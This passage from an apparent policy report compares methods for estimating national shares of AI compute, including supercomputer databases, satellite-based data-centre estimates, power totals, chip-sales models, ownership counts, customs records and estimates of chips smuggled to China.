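Other indices are built differently. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index covers 83 countries with 122 indicators, some as general as total public R&D spending. The Tony Blair Institute points out that it also draws on the Top500, so if it agreed with Stanford's tool on computing, that would not be independent confirmation. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece, puts China first and the United States tenth. It acknowledges that the United States dominates in compute, but aims to rank countries by how well they turn AI into economic output and keep control of their infrastructure.

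None of these scores can serve as K because, unlike capacity shares, they do not add up to 1, and twice the score does not mean twice the capacity. The United Arab Emirates ranked fifth in Stanford's tool for 2023, helped by investment, skilled migrants and fast internet connections, although none of its three cloud regions offered GPUs in the Oxford census of October that year.

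## Capacity measured by data-centre databases and electrical power

A more direct way to estimate K is to list the sites that hold AI chips, estimate the capacity of each one and add up the results by country. Researchers have done this with company announcements and, more recently, with satellite images. Others add up the electrical power of a country's data centres.

### A database built from announcements

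Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, defined an AI supercomputer as a set of AI chips on one campus that, when it started running, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. To find these systems, they searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025. They used a language model to help extract about 2,500 possible systems from more than 20,000 web pages, then checked them by hand. They added machines from the Top500, from Epoch AI's records of AI models and from searches by two Chinese-language analysts.

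Pilz and colleagues' database had 825 entries, but the country shares come from only 470 of them. They removed 99 entries that were too small or otherwise outside the definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be on a single site, 15 with weak evidence and 113 planned systems.

In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the remaining performance and China about 15%, the same shares that Bianchini and colleagues cite. The European Union had a little under 5%. Britain, Germany and Japan, once prominent in public supercomputing, have become marginal because companies, mostly American, now own most of the machines. The private sector's share of performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025.

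These shares measure 16-bit operations. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents, of which the study found 850,000 in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the EU. China's total is 21% of the American total in 16-bit operations but only 13% in H100-equivalents. This difference probably comes from the conversion, which compares each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports with the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip without an 8-bit mode therefore counts for about half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison.

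### What a 10 to 20% sample can show

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. National shares calculated from it can still be accurate if it covers the same fraction of each country's capacity. If coverage differs between countries, the shares can be far off, even when every country's coverage is between 10 and 20%. The table assumes 15% coverage for the rest of the world.

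| Assumed coverage | True US share | True Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal everywhere | 75% | 15% |
| 10% of American capacity, 20% of Chinese | 84% | 8% |
| 20% of American capacity, 10% of Chinese | 63% | 25% |

Coverage varies widely between owners and between chips. The database includes about 43% of the H100s that Meta was reported to own, but less than 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. It includes 20 to 37% of all the H100s and H200s that Nvidia made, but less than 4% of Google's own TPUs. Companies that sell chips or rent them out gain from publicity about large installations, while Google used its TPUs internally and had little reason to describe them. Because so many TPUs are missing, the database probably understates the American share.

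China's share also excludes the roughly one million H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. An H20 has about a seventh of an H100's raw computing power, so a million would add about 140,000 H100-equivalents, more than the study's entire Chinese total. Chinese owners have a reason not to disclose their systems, because earlier supercomputer announcements often led to American sanctions. To protect its sources, the research team withheld the names of Chinese systems and its method for finding them.

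Estimates of China's total 16-bit performance from the market-research firm IDC provide an outside check on the database compiled by Pilz and colleagues. The database covered 10% of IDC's total at the end of 2023 and 20% a year later. Chinese capacity in the database grew 3.5-fold during 2024, while IDC's total grew only 1.7-fold, so about half of the apparent growth came from finding more of the country's machines. Changing coverage also makes the longer trend doubtful. China's share in the database rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022 before falling to 15%, and Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the rise was real.

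A single disclosure can also change the measured national shares. xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, accounts for about a sixth of all the 16-bit performance in the study. If xAI had kept it secret, the American share would have been about 70% and the Chinese share about 18%.

### Finding data centres from above

Epoch AI, whose researchers worked on that study, has since moved to tracking individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how this works without the owner's cooperation. Analysts first look for possible sites in news reports, permits and satellite images. An AI data centre can look like a warehouse from above, but it has rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. The analysts then count the cooling units and measure their fans, because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat:

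IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers and networks.

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. For seven cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost the same capacity. Most sites can't be checked this way. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Estimating the number of chips adds more uncertainty, because analysts usually have to infer the chip type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

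Coverage has grown quickly. The early figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* and Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026). The September figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

| Date | Sites | Estimated share of the world's deployed AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13, all American | 15% |
| July 2026 | more than 60 | 27% |
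| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | 99 | 46% (90% interval 30–79%) |

Even at 46% of world capacity, Epoch AI's list cannot give reliable country shares by itself. Most of its sites are in the United States, although Epoch AI accepts smaller ones abroad to balance the coverage. The list mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and it can miss those below 100 MW, whose combined capacity may be substantial. If a country had 90% of the capacity on a list that covered 46% of the world total, its true share could be anywhere from 41%, if it had none of the missing capacity, to 95%, if it had all of it.

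Press reports can also fail to separate operating sites from those under construction. Liang wrote that the sites operating or under construction in July had the equivalent of 12 million H100s, "accounting for roughly 27%" of deployed compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, but *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, put the total at 20.2 million at the end of March. The 12 million probably includes capacity that did not exist yet, while the 27% refers to working machines.

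### Huawei's site at Horinger

Satellite images are most useful where owners publish little. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found that a campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest by AI capacity, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect the campus to stay far behind until at least 2028.

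The campus has three zones, but only two have enough cooling for AI work, so the estimate leaves out the third. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists the evidence for each building. In May 2026, for example, analysts judged that Building 4 was running, based on its complete structure, the cars outside, and coloured streaks in the image that showed the cooling fans were turning.

Estimating the number of chips in a finished building takes several steps. Cottier and Bye put the site's IT power for AI at up to 286 MW. Epoch AI then assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district, which leaves about 217 MW. The buildings operating in November had 170 MW of that and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 5.5% of Colossus 2's 1.475 million. The 7% figure corresponds to the 104,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects when another building opens in late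 December.

On the day it published the study, Epoch AI cut its figure for the working part of the site from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*. This 9% change makes little difference to a gap of more than tenfold, but it would matter in a comparison of two countries with similar capacity.

### A ranking that counted plans as machines

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (TRG Datacenters, 2025) ranked countries by AI computing power, using 746 clusters from Epoch AI's database. It put the United States at 39.7 million H100-equivalents and the United Arab Emirates at 23.1 million. A chart on the data-visualisation site Voronoi (2025) gave nearly the same figures and described the American total as almost half of global compute.

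The ten countries in the ranking add up to 79 million H100-equivalents. At the time, Epoch AI estimated that chip makers had delivered about 15 million to the whole world. The American figure alone is 2.6 times that estimate, and the Emirati figure is 1.5 times. Even Epoch AI's later estimate of about 20 million for the end of 2025 is smaller than either figure. The power figures show a similar gap. The ten countries have a combined 35 GW in the ranking, while all the world's AI chips needed a little over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

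Dividing each country's computing power by its chip count and by its megawatts shows where the problem is. The chip counts for the United States and South Korea come from Voronoi, and the other inputs from TRG Datacenters.

| Country | H100-equivalents | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 million | 5.7 million | 7 | 2,000 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | 188,000 | 123 | 3,600 |
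| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 54,000 | 133 | 3,000 |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 20,000 | 255 | 1,700 |
| France | 2.4 million | 989,000 | 2.4 | 1,200 |
| India | 1.2 million | 493,000 | 2.4 | 1,100 |
| China | 400,000 | 629,000 | 0.6 | 1,400 |

No chip on sale in 2025 could do the work of 123 H100s, and even a B300 does the work of fewer than three, so the ranking almost certainly counts planned sites as if they were already running. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), the database includes planned clusters, marked as such, and researchers sometimes estimate a cluster's computing power from its planned electricity supply when nobody has announced the chips. Such an entry adds millions of H100-equivalents to a country's total without adding to its chip count.

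The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. Colossus 2 has about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a third of the Emirati figure. For sites several years in the future, Epoch AI assumes that chips will continue to become 26% more energy-efficient each year, which would roughly triple computing capacity per megawatt in five years.

Pilz and colleagues kept 470 clusters after removing plans, duplicates and doubtful cases, so a list of 746 must contain many that they rejected. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* mapped the same database but used only 482 existing clusters, and its shares look very different.

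| Country | TRG Datacenters, share of the top ten | Visuals for Humans, share of existing clusters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 77.6% |
| China | 0.5% | 10.8% |

Including planned projects hurt China's standing most because the database listed few large ones there. Voronoi attributed China's low total to older processors. These could explain why the average Chinese chip is worth less than one H100, but not why China ranked behind India. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes an estimate of chip supply that gives about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly seven times the ranking's total for China, although it includes some that Chinese users rent from Western clouds.

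An error this large would make any capacity-to-demand ratio useless. The Emirates would appear to have 29% of the ten countries' capacity and an enormous surplus, while China would appear to host almost nothing. The figures continue to circulate, and in 2026 Voronoi published another chart with the 79 million total, describing it as the combined computing power of ten countries' AI clusters.

### Counting gigawatts

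Many analysts compare the electrical power of data centres instead of counting chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks more than 5,000 buildings outside China and more than 1,000 inside it. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports the firm's totals, which add up to about 111 GW.

| Region | Data-centre power | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 56 GW | 50% |
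| China | over 24 GW | 22% |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | about 15 GW | 14% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | about 14 GW | 13% |
| Latin America | about 2 GW | 2% |

The American figure is for the end of 2026, three months after publication, so it includes some construction that was unfinished at publication. It also covers all data centres, whereas the French target in an earlier section relied on a forecast of 56 GW for American AI alone in 2028.

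Everlyn and colleagues say that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of fifteen, and they blame the lack of records. ByteDance, the largest tenant, and several of the largest landlords are not publicly traded, and most of the sources are in Chinese. A range that wide makes any estimate of China's share almost meaningless. If estimates ran from 4 to 60 GW, for instance, and the rest of the world had 87 GW, China's share would be anywhere from 4% to 41%. A building-by-building count should be much more accurate, but SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

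Power is also a poor measure of how much of the computing is AI. The 99 sites on Epoch AI's list have 20.4 GW of capacity, including cooling, and about 46% of the world's AI compute. If the remaining AI chips use as much power per unit of compute, AI accounts for about 44 GW, or 40% of SemiAnalysis's total. Because the 46% is uncertain, AI's share of that total could be anywhere from 23% to 61%.

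The AI fraction probably varies by location. *China's AI compute centers*, by the consultancy Sinolytics, finds that many new data centres in western China still do general computing and storage rather than advanced AI work. A megawatt there would add as much to China's total as a megawatt at Horinger.

The computing capacity of a megawatt of AI chips also varies between sites. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, Colossus 2 has about 1,180, and the Norwegian site at Øvrebø, which has Nvidia chips, has about 1,210. Huawei's chips need roughly two and a half times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same rated speed, so a comparison in megawatts overstates the relative capacity of a country that has to use them. This has a large effect on comparisons between China and the United States.

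| What the comparison includes | China as a percentage of the United States |
|---|---|
| Power of all data centres | 43% |
| The same, adjusted for the difference in computing per megawatt between Horinger and Colossus 2 | 17% |
| The same, if AI used 30% of Chinese power and 50% of American | 10% |

The adjustments are roughly the right size. The percentages in the third row are invented, though, and the second row goes too far because many Chinese data centres use Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs and production records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, or 14% of the American amount.

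### The claim that China has 21%

In September 2026, Wu Hequan, the engineer cited earlier on token use, told a conference that China had 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46%. He expected China to reach 30% by 2030. Li, who reported the speech, does not say how capacity was measured.

These shares probably include more than AI chips, since 21% is about twice the share in chip records. They are close to the shares of electrical power in SemiAnalysis's data, 22% and 50%, which cover all data centres. That could be a coincidence, but Chinese officials usually add ordinary and AI computing together. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a government plan to raise national computing capacity to 300 exaflops (3 × 10²⁰ operations per second) at 32-bit precision by 2025. Alongside the plan, it lists 14 national supercomputing centres, 633 large data centres and 60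 centres for "intelligent computing", the Chinese term for AI work.

China's 300-exaflop total is hard to convert into H100-equivalents. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second and 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the total equals about 4.5 million H100s at the 32-bit rate or 150,000 at the 8-bit rate. Neither figure would measure China's AI capacity, because the total includes ordinary servers without listing them separately.

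Li also quotes He Baohong of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, on the growth of "comprehensive computing capacity", which also includes storage and networks. By June 2026 China's intelligent computing had grown 177% in a year, while its storage was about 11% larger than in 2025. A combined measure would hide most of that difference. If Wu's 21% includes ordinary computing, it may fairly summarise China's digital infrastructure as a whole, but using it as K in a comparison with training demand would make China look about twice as well supplied as it is.

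### Empty racks and idle chips

Everlyn and colleagues find that China has high data-centre vacancy and a shortage of AI capacity at the same time. Some observers have concluded from reports of half-empty data centres that the country has more capacity than it can use, which Everlyn and colleagues call a lazy assumption. They explain that vacancy and shortage coexist because Chinese companies first built data centres for many small tenants, then found that the new demand came from a few very large ones. The government has added to the surplus of space. According to Sinolytics, it encourages cities to build somewhat ahead of demand and subsidises construction, and more than thirty cities are developing AI centres.

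Empty racks contain no chips, so they add nothing to installed capacity. A count of megawatts usually includes them anyway, because the building has the power supply whether or not the racks are in use. Without Epoch AI's allowance for empty racks at Horinger, the estimate for the site would be almost a third higher. If 76% of racks were in use across China and 95% in the United States, both figures being assumptions, China's data-centre power would drop from 43% of the American level to 34%.

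Empty data-centre space can still be of some use to a government that fears losing access to foreign machines. Buildings and grid connections take a long time to arrange in many countries, so a country that already has them could install chips quickly if it could buy them. China needs this spare space less than most countries do, since its builders often finish a 100 MW data centre in under twelve months. It has more trouble getting chips, because American export controls limit its access to them.

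Idle chips are installed and could do more work. Epoch AI estimates that the data centres it tracks use 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, with idle time and maintenance accounting for the rest. Most of these sites are American, so idle chips are not unique to China. Power use is a poor measure of useful work, because a chip waiting for data from another chip still draws electricity.

K should include idle chips, since a country could put them to work without importing anything. For coverage, an analyst would also want to know why they are idle. Chips that lack only customers are spare capacity, but a slow network, or software that engineers can't get to run on them, may keep others from ever reaching their rated speed. Pilz and colleagues warn that systems with Chinese-designed chips may fall short in this way because their software is less mature than Nvidia's.

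### Capacity scattered over many sites

Adding up a country's chips treats a hundred small clusters as equal to one large one. The difference matters little for inference, since each cluster can serve its own users. Training a large model is harder to divide among clusters, because the chips must repeatedly exchange weight updates and sit idle when the connections are slow.

By the earlier calculation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about a month on 50,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of rated speed. If a country's 50,000 chips are split into ten separate clusters of 5,000, its capacity share is unchanged, but any one cluster would need ten months for the run, and the model might be out of date by then. Linking the clusters would shorten the run only if the connections were fast enough and all ten owners agreed to stop their other jobs at the same time.

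The EU is in roughly this position. Pilz and colleagues counted 50,000 H100-equivalents across all member states, a quarter of what xAI had at one site. Including machines the study missed, the true total was perhaps 250,000 to 500,000, spread over many owners and countries. The European Commission's nineteen AI factories would have at most 25,000 each, or 475,000 in total. Pooling them could help a European developer with an occasional large run, but researchers who had booked the machines for smaller projects would have to wait.

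Distance between sites is becoming less of an obstacle to training a single model. Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 on machines at several sites, and OpenAI reportedly did the same with GPT-4.5. Pilz and colleagues expect more of this as companies struggle to find enough power in one place, and suggest that a company's total compute may then matter more than its largest cluster. But those companies own or control the machines at every site and can design the links between them. A group of public computing centres with different chips, rules and budgets would find it much harder to train a model together.

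Databases seldom record the network details an analyst would need to measure training capacity. Pilz and colleagues counted each campus as one system because public reports rarely describe the network. They note that an owner can improve a weak network fairly cheaply, for about 10 to 20% of the system's cost. Epoch AI's newer list usually groups buildings less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. An analyst could estimate training shares by leaving out clusters below a chosen size, but Europe's share would depend on the size chosen.

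### Forecasts and announced projects

Announcements affect forecasts of capacity shares even more than they affected the 2025 ranking. China's 24 GW excludes about 20 GW of projects with a delivery date and another 30 GW that companies have announced without one. Adding the dated projects would raise China's share of the world's data-centre power from 22% to 34%, and adding the undated ones as well would raise it to 46%. Both calculations leave out other countries' plans. That is an obvious error, but a milder version of it is hard to avoid when only some countries publish their plans.

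Epoch AI has a stricter rule: it includes a future site only if construction has begun and completion seems likely, which limits most of its projections to the next two or three years. Plans can still change after construction begins, as when Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

The *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a scenario project, puts Europe's present share of global AI compute at 5%. Its epilogue describes a policy change that would raise the share to 15% by 2031. Large data centres take years to build, so most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 and 2031, and only if Europe took the decision in 2026. The 15% is a target, not a prediction or a sum of announced projects, and the forecast works out when the capacity would have to arrive to meet it.

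Because world AI compute is growing, Europe would have to more than triple its capacity to triple its share. If the world total increased tenfold by 2031, a figure chosen only for illustration, Europe's capacity would have to increase thirtyfold. Its existing machines would make up little of that capacity, and it would need to host about 16% of everything built in the meantime, three times its present share.

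The forecast compares the target with Europe's share of world GDP, which it puts at about 25%. On that figure, Europe's ratio of capacity to demand would rise from 0.2 to 0.6. Doan, Levy and Storchan, who also used GDP in their proposal for Europe, put the share at 16%, on which the ratio would rise from 0.31 to 0.94. The same data centres would therefore leave Europe either well short of its proportionate share or close to it, depending on the GDP figure used.

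## Capacity measured by chip sales, ownership and customs records

Lists of data centres leave out sites that nobody has found. An analyst can avoid that gap by starting with the few companies that sell the chips. Most of them report revenue every quarter, so their accounts can give a fairly complete world total. The analyst then has to divide that total among countries, using either the nationality of the buyers or customs records of where the chips went.

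### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI estimates the sales of six chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. For Nvidia, the largest, the calculation is

chips of one type = computing revenue × share from that type ÷ average revenue per chip.

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue and separates computing from networking, which covers the cables and switches that link chips. Computing revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. Epoch AI assumes that about 95 to 99% of this revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and rented computing.

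The next step is to split this revenue among chip types. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish a breakdown, but its executives describe the mix when they present quarterly results. For example, Blackwell, the generation after Hopper (which includes the H100), brought in about $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025.

Prices are harder to establish because large customers negotiate discounts, and because Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside complete servers, whose other parts also add to its revenue. Epoch AI uses press reports, analysts' estimates and production costs to estimate a price of $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200, the main Blackwell chip at the time. At $37,000 each, $11 billion pays for about 297,000 chips. A B200 has about 2.5 times the rated 8-bit speed of an H100, so the quarter's Blackwell sales come to roughly 740,000 H100-equivalents. The total would be 655,000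 at the highest price in the range and 833,000 at the lowest.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later announced how many chips the company had shipped outside China by October 2025, so the model can be checked against Nvidia's own figures. The last row of the table converts both sets of figures at 2.5 H100-equivalents per Blackwell chip.

| Shipped by October 2025 | Huang's figures | Epoch AI's model |
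|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4 million | 4.3 million |
| Blackwell chips | 3 million | 2.54 million |
| Both generations | 7 million | 6.84 million |
| H100-equivalents | 11.5 million | 10.7 million |

The totals differ by 2% in chips but by 7% in computing power, because the older, slower generation makes up more of the sales in the model. Huang spoke of six million Blackwells, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so reading his number as a count of chips would double the Blackwell total.

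Huang also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip. Epoch AI estimates it at $126 billion, which implies 5 million chips at that price or 4.2 million at $30,000. Huang's figures are too round to determine which price is right, but they show that the method gives a far more accurate world total for Nvidia than any of the data-centre lists.

### Chips whose makers disclose less

Google does not say how many TPUs it has, but it buys them from the chip company Broadcom, which reports its revenue from AI products. That revenue was $20 billion in 2025. Custom processors made up about 65% of it, or $13 billion, and Google probably accounted for about $12 billion of that. To turn the money into chips, Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to produce and adds Broadcom's profit:

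price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin).

The margin could be from 50 to 65%. A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at the lower margin and about $14,300 at the higher one. If Google had spent the whole $12 billion on TPUv7s, it would have received 1.2 million chips at the lower price or 840,000 at the higher one.

Estimates of a company's chip holdings can be far off when the company hasn't disclosed them. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated, mainly from two large data centres, that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon announced 1.4 million. A Trainium2 is about two thirds as fast as an H100, so the correction lowered the estimated world total by about 730,000 H100-equivalents.

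Outside analysts' estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei would make in 2025 vary fourfold. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, and the investment firm Bernstein projected 700,000. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, although it may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Estimates of China's own production are therefore much less certain than counts of its Nvidia imports.

### Who owns the chips

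Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides these sales among buyers. Some chips are easy to assign. Through 2025, Google's TPUs belonged to Google and Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. Huawei's chips, and those that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with American export controls, went almost entirely to Chinese companies. For the rest of Nvidia's and AMD's sales, the researchers rely on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. They count chips that a developer rents from a cloud company as the cloud company's.

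Epoch AI reports that, by this count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share has been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 25%, or 5 million H100-equivalents, of which almost 4 million were TPUs. Its share therefore depends mostly on the estimates of Broadcom's sales and prices. If the TPU total were at the low end of its confidence interval, 3.1 million, Google's share would be about 22%.

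The remaining 24% belonged to other cloud companies, AI developers, governments and businesses in many countries. SpaceXAI had about 3% of the world total. American companies therefore owned at least 74% and, if they also owned nearly all the other unassigned chips, as much as 95%. No comparable figure exists for France, India or Japan, whose companies' chips are counted in the unassigned remainder.

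Shares of ownership are usually more reliable than the chip counts used to calculate them. If the estimate of all Nvidia chips is 10% too high, the estimates for most companies that buy from Nvidia are also about 10% too high, and much of the error cancels when the analyst divides a company's count by the total. The error does not cancel for a company such as Google, which relies mainly on its own chips.

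None of this shows where the chips are. Epoch AI's ownership count does not cover location, and Epoch AI notes that American hyperscalers commonly build data centres abroad. Microsoft's chips in Norway are part of the American 71%, but they are counted under Norway in K, the capacity share by location.

### What customs records add

Most AI chips come from Taiwan, so nearly every other country has to import them. Customs officers record these imports at the border, wherever the buyer has its headquarters. Epoch AI's database of chip imports, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced in October 2026, is the source of the earlier estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The database combines customs records with figures for domestic production, so China's 10% includes chips that China makes itself.

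The principle is the one energy statisticians use for oil or gas:

chips that stay = imports − exports + domestic production.

Domestic production is small almost everywhere. China is the main exception, but another Epoch AI estimate puts Huawei's 2026 production of AI compute at less than 4% of Nvidia's. The result therefore depends mainly on how well trade records show which goods are AI chips and where they end up.

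The American share of 72% in the customs figures is close to the five hyperscalers' 71% in the ownership figures, but this is a coincidence. The customs figure covers chips in the United States, whoever owns them. The ownership figure includes the hyperscalers' data centres abroad and leaves out CoreWeave, SpaceXAI and every other American owner.

### Codes that hide the chips

Customs authorities classify goods by international product codes, none of which is reserved for AI chips. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data platform OEC, uses the code for processors and controllers to approximate trade in AI chips and a code for miscellaneous data-processing machines to approximate trade in servers. World imports in 2023 were $304 billion under the first code and $35 billion under the second. Codes this broad also cover the processors in ordinary computers, as World Trade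 Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* explains.

Nvidia's accounts suggest how poorly customs codes match AI hardware. Its computing revenue was $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that covers most of 2023. That was only about an eighth of the trade in processors, so most of those processors had nothing to do with AI. It was also more than the entire trade under the server code, so many of Nvidia's products must have crossed borders under other codes or as separate chips.

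Chip import figures also leave out chips that arrive inside other goods, because customs records list a server, car or phone as the finished product. The United States reported only about $40 billion in chip imports in 2023, out of world chip exports of around $800 billion. Yet AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), a study from an American think tank, calculates that the country's net imports must be about 15% of the world's chips to account for what it uses. Chip import figures alone therefore greatly understate how many chips the United States, the country with the most AI compute, buys from abroad.

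Customs records also give values in dollars, which analysts have to convert into computing power. The table uses approximate prices from Epoch AI for chips sold without servers.

| Chip | Price | Chips for $1 billion | H100-equivalents for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 12,500 |
| H100 | $28,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| B200 | $37,000 | 27,000 | 68,000 |

A billion dollars buys more than five times as much computing power in B200s as in H20s. Export controls limited Chinese buyers to the H20 for much of 2024 and early 2025, so China's share of world spending on AI chips would overstate its share of computing power.

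### Hubs and mirror data

Many shipments pass through one country on the way to another. AEI points out that United Nations trade data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate, so a chip that goes from Taiwan to Hong Kong and then to Shenzhen counts as an export twice. Subtracting a hub's exports from its imports removes the duplication if the hub records both.

Malaysia is the most important case for AI. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Some of this equipment surely went into Malaysia's own data centres, which have attracted heavy foreign investment, but the export figures alone cannot show how much stayed in the country.

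Statisticians can look for missing re-exports by comparing mirror data, which are two countries' records of the same trade. Juniewicz made this comparison for servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Mirror records seldom match, even in honest trade. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value while exporters do not, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. These differences could explain a gap of perhaps a tenth, but China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's. A better innocent explanation is that importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sent next. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore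 could then appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore. Juniewicz describes the gap as consistent with smuggling, but the two totals alone cannot establish that smuggling caused it.

In the largest case that American prosecutors have brought, servers worth $2.5 billion contained about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.9% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Counting them in China instead of Malaysia would raise China's share by less than one percentage point, but they could make up much of the capacity that import records attribute to Malaysia.

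### Smuggled chips and China's share

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute.

The estimate combines two calculations. The first adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false or exaggerated allegations and for undiscovered cases, giving a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by the amount each one sells, giving 700,000.

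Most of the uncertainty comes from the undiscovered cases. If investigators had correctly identified 200,000 H100-equivalents, the total would be 250,000 if they had found 80% of it, but 2 million if they had found only 10%. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggled compute is discovered. It bases this partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may or may not resemble chip smuggling.

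Averaging the two calculations gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is narrower than either has alone. The narrower range is justified if their errors are unrelated, but some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, so the true range may be wider. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reached a similar estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. His estimate offers only limited confirmation, because both studies build on earlier work by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

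Chips and H100-equivalents are easy to confuse in these estimates. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips. That number is close to Zakaria's 452,000 H100-equivalents, which represent only 378,000 chips. It is also close to the 466,000 chips behind the Epoch AI median, which count as about 660,000 H100-equivalents because many are Blackwells.

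The world total already includes smuggled Nvidia chips, because Nvidia sold them. Counting them as Chinese therefore raises China's share and lowers the share of the country where they were previously counted. The table assumes a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 1.2 million that China had bought legally or made itself. Epoch AI's comparison of reported smuggling cases with China's other supplies implies the second figure.

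| Smuggled H100-equivalents | China's total | Smuggled part of China's total | China's share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 0% | 6% |
| 290,000 (low estimate) | 1.5 million | 19% | 7% |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.9 million | 35% | 9% |
| 1.6 million (high estimate) | 2.8 million | 57% | 14% |

The first row is slightly above the "just over 5%" in the ownership count because both inputs are rounded. China's median share is close to the 10% in the customs-based estimate. Customs records may capture some chips that sellers' records assign to other countries, as China's record of servers from Malaysia suggests. The similarity between the two shares is still weak evidence, because the customs estimate covers a longer period and a different set of chips.

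Chinese developers accounted for 7% of the training compute on the mid-2025 list of large models. If that figure is used as China's share of demand, its capacity-to-demand ratio is 0.9 without smuggled chips, 1.3 at the median smuggling estimate and 2 at the high estimate. Whether China appears to have a shortage or a surplus therefore depends on the smuggling estimate. Even at the high estimate, China's capacity is a small fraction of the American total.

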